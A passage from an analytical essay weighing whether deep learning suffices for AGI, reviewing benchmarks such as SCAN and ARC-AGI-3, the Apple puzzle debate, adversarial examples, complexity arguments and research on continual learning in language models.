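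It still failed every command in the length test. Marcus could fairly argue that the training had made more problems familiar to the network without teaching it to solve unfamiliar ones. But a larger network had already passed the length test. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones, and it scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN. With ordinary chain-of-thought examples, the same model scored only 16% on the length test, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

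Zhou and colleagues had the model write its answers in a compact code, which a short script expanded into actions. Both solutions kept the network, but deep learning closed the "jump" gap by itself, while closing the length gap also took a method devised by a person and a small conventional program.

### Adapting to new tasks

The ARC-AGI series comes close to the test of adaptation that Rohrer wanted. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scoring uses hidden puzzles.

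*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the newest version, also covers the history of the first two. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, used no deep learning. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations, an approach that dominated for the next three years. Deep learning took over in 2024, when networks began to train further on the examples in each test puzzle and models such as OpenAI's o3 learned to reason at length before answering.

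| Version | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | About 20% | Search over hand-written operations |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 53.5% | Networks trained further during the test |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Over 96% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% | Small network with limited computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | Best LLMs |
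| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management |

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first version but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that scores on the second version were between a third and a half of those on the first, whether a system used neural networks, program search or both. If so, the difficulty was not specific to deep learning. But the best network in the survey fell only from about 96% to 84.6%, at about twice the cost per puzzle. An average person scored 60%.

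High scores on these two versions probably overstate how well models adapt. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train it on the successful ones, so that little in the hidden set is new to it. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

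ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but blind trial and error lowers the score.

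*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that LLMs at first scored 0% on a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, while a method that mapped each game's states as a graph and explored them systematically did much better. For a while, then, adding a part seemed more useful than making the network bigger. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, predicted that success would require new capabilities in exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals.

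Memory turned out to be especially important. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so poorly. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it (a method called compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

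OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model decide which notes to carry forward, and 98.6% with a harness that preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. With the second harness, Astra scored the 99.9% at a slightly lower reasoning setting, and 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

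The second harness supplied no rules and no game-solving program, so the difference shows that Astra could work out nearly all the games if it could keep its train of thought. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair way to measure progress from Sol to Astra is to compare 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

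ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and by that criterion Astra has only narrowed the gap. But the people in the human baseline kept their thoughts between moves, so the second harness arguably gives a fairer comparison. With that harness, at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but that prediction failed in about six months.

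Deep learning was the main reason this gap closed, though ordinary software that manages the record also helped. Astra did use symbols, but it invented them. Its notes recorded positions, rules and planned moves in an algebraic shorthand. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict how patrols would move.

Some doubt remains about how new the games were to Astra. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it can still be trained on many invented games. The games also follow fixed rules and have definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI.

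Physical tasks are much further from solved. In a November 2026 test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot after five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine could steer it through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest benchmark score, 71 out of 100. The models controlled the robot by writing code, so its controls may be partly responsible for the failures.

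### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested whether models that reason at length can follow a procedure as it gets longer. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs requires at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disc raised the difficulty by a known amount.

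Ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

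Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. He noted that the largest towers required more text than the models could produce. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, or over 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move, and the limit was about 64,000. He also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote it correctly. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

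His objections don't explain all the failures. A ten-disc tower takes 1,023 moves, which fit within the limit. Small errors may explain some of the failures, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row. But one model could solve a tower that took 31 moves but not a river crossing that took 11, so length cannot be the only cause.

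*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments with corrections. Once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, the models solved versions with over 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

The experiment therefore found a weakness in the models of early 2025, but a narrower one than the paper's title suggested. For puzzles with a known procedure, a neural network can get around it by writing code for an added interpreter to run. People also make mistakes in long sequences of moves, and few would take this as evidence that they cannot reason.

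### Fooling images and the use of networks as parts

Ben Goertzel's 2015 paper, *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?*, bears more directly on the component claim. He discussed two failures of image networks. They could classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects with high confidence, and they could misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call inputs designed to cause such mistakes adversarial examples.

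Goertzel suspected that both failures came from poor internal representations. A person sees a face as an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might rely on many small statistical clues that happen to separate the training images. He thought such representations would also make it hard to connect networks to the other parts of an AGI. His proposed remedy, networks whose internal states reflect how objects break down into parts, would still be deep learning.

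His argument contains two predictions, and one has held up much better than the other. As he expected, ordinary networks can still be fooled by small, deliberate changes to an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports a record accuracy of 74% on small images that an attacker had altered slightly, whereas networks classify nearly all the unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues expected larger networks to level off at about 90%. People also reached only about 90%, because some alterations changed what the picture seemed to show.

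The second prediction, that such networks would combine poorly with other parts, was wrong. They work well with other parts in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof and today's agents. But a network can be extremely useful in a combined system and still have flaws that the added search may not correct. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, combines a network with tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into positions it misjudged, even though ordinary amateurs could beat that opponent.

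### The claims so far

Most of Marcus's ten concerns have narrowed since 2018. To illustrate deep learning's need for large amounts of data, he defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21. He noted that people can use the word at once, whereas deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. An LLM can now learn such a word from one sentence in its prompt. But it acquired that ability from far more text than any person could read, and Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners on ARC-AGI-2 needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

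Trust remains a problem. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from 92%. This is how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of saying so. On a test with real spreadsheets and reports, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A professional with that record would need close supervision.

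| Claim | Late 2026 | Main cause of any change |
|---|---|---|
| Rohrer: switching context | Closed for many tasks in text, open in physical settings | Deep learning |
| Rohrer: planning | Closed in simple games, open for handling objects | Deep learning; added search in Go |
| Rohrer: generalization | Narrowed, and no longer limited to image-like data | Deep learning |
| Rohrer: adaptation | Nearly closed in games with fixed rules | Deep learning and record-keeping software |
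| Goertzel: adversarial examples | Open | Some gains from deep learning |
| Goertzel: networks make poor parts | Refuted | Hybrids with search and checkers |
| Marcus 1: data hunger | Narrowed in use, open in training | Deep learning |
| Marcus 2: shallow transfer | Narrowed | Deep learning |
| Marcus 3: hierarchical structure | Nearly closed on SCAN | Deep learning, with prompts and a script for length |
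| Marcus 4: open-ended inference | Narrowed | Deep learning |
| Marcus 5: transparency | Open | None sufficient |
| Marcus 6: use of prior knowledge | Narrowed | Deep learning and search tools |
| Marcus 7: cause and correlation | Narrowed in simple games | Deep learning |
| Marcus 8: a changing world | Open | Partial help from search tools |
| Marcus 9: trust | Open, with some improvement | Deep learning; proof checkers in mathematics |
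| Marcus 10: hard to engineer with | Open | None sufficient |

These verdicts involve judgement, particularly where a result covers only part of a claim. Still, deep learning accounted for most of the improvement wherever a gap in ability closed or narrowed, and added parts usually made networks more useful instead of replacing them. The main exception is the early program search on ARC-AGI, which networks later overtook.

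Deep learning could lead to AGI without closing every open gap. An AI could match people across nearly all cognitive tasks while remaining opaque and difficult to engineer with, so concerns 5 and 10 could both be right without affecting the forecast. Trustworthiness and the ability to handle a changing world matter much more, because an AI that often invents answers or can't keep up with events falls short of people at most jobs. Keeping up with events is closely related to continual learning, the ability of an AI to learn after deployment and retain what it learns.

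### Arguments from principle

A proof that deep learning can't reach AGI would be more decisive than any list of failures. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she can use, without errors, and who may use any learning method. From these examples, she must find a program A, of limited length, that satisfies:

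Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program only needs to beat random guessing by a margin, ε, that does not become negligible as situations get more complex.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method that always found such a program could also solve a problem that complexity theorists consider intractable. That problem is to tell whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. They conclude that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable too, since the time required would grow explosively with the complexity of the situations.

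Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), points out that the proof assumes a learning method must cope with data constructed to be as hard as possible. An engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is that hard to learn. Similarly, powers of ten are easy to factorise even though no known method quickly factorises every large number.

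Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would have to define "human-like" precisely, and it would have to account for each learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which may happen to suit human behaviour. He is right that the conclusion about AGI doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits what a learner can do with arbitrary data. Even a repaired proof would not favour systems without deep learning, because it would cover any method that finds a program from examples, including symbolic ones.

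In *The AI Race*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Sublime (2024) argues less formally that deep networks are poor candidates for AGI because of four supposed limits. The first is that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed, so changing them means retraining from scratch. This is true of a network that accepts only chess positions, but a fixed interface can still be general. A person has the same eyes and hands for life, and an LLM that reads and writes text can operate software that did not exist when it was trained. Developers can also add image input to a trained LLM by attaching an image network and continuing training, without starting from scratch.

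The second limit is that gradient descent requires a differentiable objective, one with a slope that the algorithm can follow. But reinforcement learning can use a reward that has no slope. If p is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, w is one of its weights and R is the reward, the algorithm can estimate the direction of improvement by averaging:

R · ∂(log p)/∂w

Only p has to change smoothly with the weights. The reward R can come from the result of a Go game or from a proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof. Finding a good reward for open-ended work is still difficult, so a weaker version of the objection holds.

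Sublime's third limit is that gradient-based learning cannot accommodate hard rules. This supports the component claim at most, because search code and proof checkers can apply hard rules outside the network, and AlphaProof learns from the results.

The last limit concerns systems that improve by training repeatedly on their own output. Sublime uses a function, L, to measure how far a system's abilities extend beyond its training examples, and assumes that L approaches zero as the examples increase. He infers that improvement must eventually stop. But L would also approach zero if the examples came to cover every problem, because there would be nothing left to extend to. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, although 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Any ceiling may also be above human level, as it was in Go.

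Sublime also took the existence of separate systems for games, images and conversation as proof that none of them was general. That evidence is weaker now. According to OpenAI, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has finished a Pokémon game from images of the screen and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Despite his criticisms, Sublime expected in 2024 that deep learning would remain the dominant AI technology for decades. If he is right and AGI arrives within those decades, the first AGI could easily contain deep networks, even if it also needs other components.

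## Judging the gap in learning after deployment

A new employee who starts slowly is usually much better after a year because she has learned from the work, but an LLM that did the same job for a year would normally finish with the weights it started with. Critics of LLMs named continual learning more often than any other missing ability in 2025 and 2026. A model that scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, could reach at most 90% on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

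### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers finish training a model before they release it, and its weights then stay fixed, so a user's praise for an answer doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives two reasons not to update the weights constantly: hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

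*In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds a commercial reason. Before and after release, a model goes through benchmarks, security reviews, software tests and sometimes outside approval, and the results apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those results describe a model that is no longer in use. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might not be valid for a model that kept learning.

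Laboratories therefore freeze weights partly by choice. A laboratory that could safely update a model every night might still prefer to do it every few months. But updates can also make a model forget what it learned in training, a technical problem that neural networks have had for decades.

### How new learning overwrites old

Researchers call this problem **catastrophic forgetting**. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites a paper on it from 1989.

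Suppose two tasks share a single weight, w. The best value of w is 2 for task A and 6 for task B, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. After training on A, w is 2. Gradient descent on B then moves w to 6, which reduces the error on B from 16 to 0 but raises the error on A from 0 to 16. Gradient descent doesn't prevent this rise because the error on B contains no information about A.

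No single value of w solves both tasks, but a network can forget a task even when some setting of its weights would solve both. If we add a second weight, v, which only task B uses, task A still requires w = 2 and task B now requires w + v = 6, so w = 2 and v = 4 would solve both. But if training on B alone starts from w = 2 and v = 0, gradient descent changes both weights equally, because they affect the error on B equally. It stops at w = 4 and v = 2, where the error on B is zero but the error on A has risen to 4.

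The example also shows how the usual remedies work. Training on A and B together leads to w = 2 and v = 4, which is why developers mix old data with new, though this means processing the old data again. They can also freeze w and train only v. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies this idea to LLMs by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. It works for modest changes, but Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which would be a poor way to produce a motorcycle repair manual. A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, lets w change but penalizes moving weights that matter to earlier tasks.

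### Context, notes and weights

An LLM can use new information without changing its weights if it is in the model's **context window**, the text the model can process at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. The model can follow instructions and copy methods from this text, sometimes very well. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, keeping a fuller record can greatly improve performance within a task. But once the text leaves the window, the model can no longer use it.

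**External memory**, such as notes that agents save to a file, lasts longer. Anthropic's "Dreaming" feature, which has agents review their history after a session, raised task-completion rates at the legal technology firm Harvey, according to PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*. A note can preserve a fact exactly, but the model has to find the note and already know enough to understand it.

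**Weight updates** change the model itself. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested them with invented news from 2030 to 2035, so no model could have seen the answers in training. In their method, Synapse, one LLM turns the new events into articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and a second model trains on this material. Inc. Russia reports that after this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% after one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was largest on questions that linked several events. However, the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for those.

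Companies already sell repeated updates of this kind. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory collects data on how a customer's open model performs at work and retrains the model on that data, with people controlling the process. The model improves after deployment, but in batches. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay circulating by June 2026, held that no frontier model could yet update its weights during use. It argued that such learning might let a model form new abstractions, whereas context only lets it work with the ones it already has.

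### Networks that train while they read

**Test-time training** updates part of a network while it is answering. The 2024 winners on ARC-AGI-1 did this by training on the examples in each puzzle. A more general version builds the training into the architecture, by using a small network as a memory. As text comes in, the model turns each token into a key, k, and a value, v, and the memory M learns to produce the value when it receives the key. In simplified form, its error and its update are:

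E = (M(k) − v)²

M ← αM − η · ∂E/∂M

α controls how much of the old memory survives, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that the memory is a single number that multiplies the key, and that it starts at 0. Let k be 1, v be 4, α be 1 and η be 0.25. The first update moves the memory to 2. If the same pair appears again, the memory moves only to 3, because the value is now less of a surprise.

Google's **Titans** architecture, first published in December 2024, places a memory like this beside a larger core network. The memory changes most when the text is unexpected, while the core stays frozen. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compared Titans with ordinary transformers, an earlier test-time training design and their own model, Hope. The common-sense scores below come from models with 1.3 billion weights. The other two columns come from a separate experiment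 where models had to find information in about 16,000 tokens of text.

| Model | Common-sense tests | Finding a number | Finding one entry among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4% | 94.2% | 61.4% |
| Test-time training | 55.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Titans | 56.8% | 75.4% | 8.2% |
| Hope | 58.0% | 78.2% | 14.8% |

The models with a learned memory did slightly better on common-sense questions but much worse at finding details. Attention keeps a separate record of every token, whereas a small memory compresses the tokens and loses some information. None of these tests measured learning over weeks or months. In the designs that Behrouz and colleagues describe, the memory also starts each new text from a state learned in training, so it does not by itself carry lessons from one text to the next. This makes it closer to a more efficient long context than to an employee's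 experience.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues see a transformer as learning at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

**Nested Learning** adds update speeds between these extremes. Its model, Hope, contains a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. The fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon lose it, while the slow ones change less and retain more. If a fast block forgets something, a slower one can restore part of it. Hope also includes a version of Titans that adjusts how it updates itself.

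To test this on existing models, the researchers split the layers of Meta's Llama 3 into blocks with different speeds and trained the modified model on another 15 billion tokens. It then learned categories of text in stages, such as 77 kinds of bank customer question. It was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, than a version that relied only on its context, and than a method with a separate external learner.

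In another test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned from its context could translate each language when it was taught separately. When the languages came in sequence, its performance dropped almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results for separate languages.

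This is good evidence that a deep network can forget much less, but learning two languages or a list of categories is far less than a person learns over a career. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on adding new categories and that their methods often fail in other settings, such as robotics. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, has complained that standard benchmarks measure how capable agents are, not how much they learn.

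*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented the approach as a way to reduce or even completely avoid catastrophic forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Hope was probably making the model "forget a little bit less". He said people still had to supply neatly prepared data, whereas a human-level learner would have to collect its own data from new experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Behrouz also doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

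### Sleep and self-editing

Google's next step was to give a model scheduled periods of "sleep". *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) introduced the method in June, and Google Research publicised it on 27 October. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the steps:

1. While "awake", the model takes in information and holds it in fast, short-term components.
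2. When it "sleeps", it stops taking input and activates small groups of weights that it has not used before.
3. It trains these new weights to reproduce what the short-term components contain, then clears the short-term components for reuse.
4. In a "dreaming" stage, it generates practice material that mixes its areas of knowledge, selects the useful examples and trains on them.

The third step resembles training v while keeping w fixed. When the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in sequence, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, while ordinary further training and learning from context both led to forgetting. The method also taught the model facts from documents better than ordinary further training did. These are the developers' own results, and Google has not said that any of its products uses the method.

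Another paper also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, applies a similar idea to long tasks. Before the model clears its record of recent text, it goes over that text several times and stores what it needs in fast-changing weights. It updates these weights using a local rule learned in training.

Other researchers have let models edit weights directly. In a November 2026 preprint, a team from the University of Illinois and five other American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded mathematics answers and a place to run code, but no training tools. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either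 made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November. For now it demonstrates a new way to change a network, but continual learning would need many such changes to build on one another.

### How serious the gap is

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning a central issue in the debate about AGI timelines. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called its absence a huge bottleneck. In a thread reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, he argued that large companies had been slow to use LLMs because the models lacked basic abilities that make human workers useful, not because managers were too cautious. According to a summary of the 2025 piece, he forecast human-like learning on the job by 2032.

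In December 2025 he added an argument, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Laboratories were paying to train models specially to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other software. He argued that this would be pointless if models would soon learn such things at work, and that otherwise AGI was not close. But training beforehand can be useful even for fast learners. People learn quickly at work and still go to university first, because teaching common skills once is cheaper than having every employer start from nothing. Still, heavy spending on training suggests that the laboratories did not expect a complete solution to learning at work within months.

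Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With a month of the year left, the published evidence does not support Douglas's prediction. Sleep and Hope are research results, Trajectory retrains models in batches, and Forrester found in September that what Astra learned ended with the session. A laboratory might have an unpublished solution, and someone could call long contexts and good notes satisfying, since Douglas's wording doesn't include a test. But no public result shows a leading model steadily improving at a job over months by updating its weights. Amodei's more cautious statement is harder to check, though researchers made progress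 on forgetting in 2026.

Some people doubt that a separate solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that LLMs would be transformational even if they never learned continually. That may be true, but they could be transformational without being AGI. Lambert's view is more relevant here, and it depends on whether context can replace changes to the weights.

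### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to learn more like the brain does, argues that notes can't replace real learning. His example of real learning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random weights and reaches expert level because each improvement builds on earlier ones. He points out that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years of learning.

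Byrnes then imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout. The learner changes its weights a million times, and the transformer trains to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes accepts that it might copy moves at the skill levels it has seen. He does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that the learner never showed it. To do that, it would have to simulate millions of successive weight changes using only its activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do so, but a real transformer can't perform enough successive steps. The practical way to find out what the learning algorithm would do next is to run it, but a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

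Another of his thought experiments, which nobody has actually run, concerns an LLM whose training data contains no linear algebra. Someone puts several textbooks on the subject into its context and asks it to develop the ideas further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model has to work everything out again for each token it produces.

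One critic replied that a model could write explanations for itself and start later passes from them, which is how chain of thought solves problems too long for a single pass. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of the textbook. But a good explanation can save a reader many steps, so his answer assumes that no explanation could save enough steps for a model with a limited number of layers. He may be right about whole new fields of science. Much ordinary work requires less learning, since an LLM that already knows accounting only has to learn how one company does it.

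Another objection was that modern LLMs do more than imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards them for results, so they can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, and longer tasks put more pressure on them to learn as they go. Byrnes conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between claims, but said that his main point did not depend on how much of a modern LLM's ability comes from imitation. The objection is a good answer to the claim that LLMs can only copy people, but it does not show that they learn after release, because reinforcement learning normally stops when developers freeze the weights. Reinforcement learning could produce a model that learns well within its context, though critics and defenders agree that it would be an inefficient way to do so.

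In a small experiment, one commenter trained an LSTM to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several gambling machines pays best. The LSTM was trained on 50 steps and kept learning successfully until the 100th. So a network with fixed weights can imitate a learning process and carry it somewhat further. This ability would have to scale up, though, because the algorithm only has to remember a few totals, while Byrnes is concerned with learners that change millions of weights.

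### Where a solution would come from

Byrnes's argument counts against frozen LLMs but not against deep learning. He expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, using a learning algorithm that updates the weights by gradient descent or something similar. His examples of successful learners include deep networks that play games. His preferred solution would probably qualify as deep learning on the broad definition.

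The same is true of the other attempts to change weights. Test-time training, Titans and Hope all use gradient descent inside layered networks, and Search Engine Journal reports that the sleep method works within a fixed architecture. Lee and colleagues' learned local rule and the Illinois model's direct edits are less conventional. Someone who accepts only gradient-based learning as deep learning might exclude those updates, but would still count the networks that receive them.

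External memory is the main addition from outside deep learning. If the first AGI stores its experience in a database and never changes its weights, that favors the claim that deep learning is one component of AGI over the claim that it is sufficient. The system would still need a neural network to decide what to save and to interpret it later.

Systems without neural networks have one advantage in learning after deployment. A database can store a new fact without damaging any old one, and a program made of explicit rules can often add a rule without retraining. This would be a strong reason to look outside deep learning if forgetting were the only obstacle to AGI. But such systems would also have to match what LLMs can already do with language, code and unfamiliar problems, and attaching a database to an LLM is easier than giving a database those abilities.

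The gap's larger effect on the forecast may be to give researchers with other designs more time to overtake deep learning. If Patel is right and human-like learning arrives around 2032, they have several more years than they would have had if Douglas had been right about 2026.

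## Checking whether the proposed alternatives use deep learning

LeCun and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, doubt that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. Their two start-ups raised about $2.1 billion in total in the spring of 2026. Even if one of these companies overtakes the LLM developers, the first AGI will still use deep learning unless the winning design works without it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* groups the alternatives into world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI, but notes that there is little hard evidence that making LLMs larger will soon stop working.

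### Predicting abstract states

LeCun's case against LLMs is strongest on the physical world. Text consists of separate words, so a network can give each possible next word a probability. Video is much harder to predict in full. Nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be a second from now, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. LeCun also holds that intelligence starts with action, which a learner cannot practise through text. In March 2026 he granted that LLMs were becoming very good at writing code, but said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He still called them a dead end in July, according to Dina's (2026) *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

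His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen. When a robot uses it, training reduces this error:

error = | P(f(x), a) − f(y) |

Here x is the current camera image, a is an action, and y is the image that follows. The encoder f and the predictor P are both networks. f turns an image into a list of numbers, and P estimates the list for y. Because the error is the difference between lists rather than between pixels, f can leave out details such as leaves.

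This freedom creates a problem called collapse. If f gave a list of zeros for every image, P could always predict zeros, and the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. One remedy is to calculate f(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives no error signal. Another is to require the lists for different images to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, which rules out giving every image the same list.

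In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer encoder with about a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the representations of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second transformer, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions.

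The system controls an arm by planning toward a photograph of the goal. A planner draws 800 random actions, and the predictor estimates the result of each. The planner keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one move, and the process starts again. Choosing a move takes about 16 seconds.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a network that learned to copy demonstrated actions.

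| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
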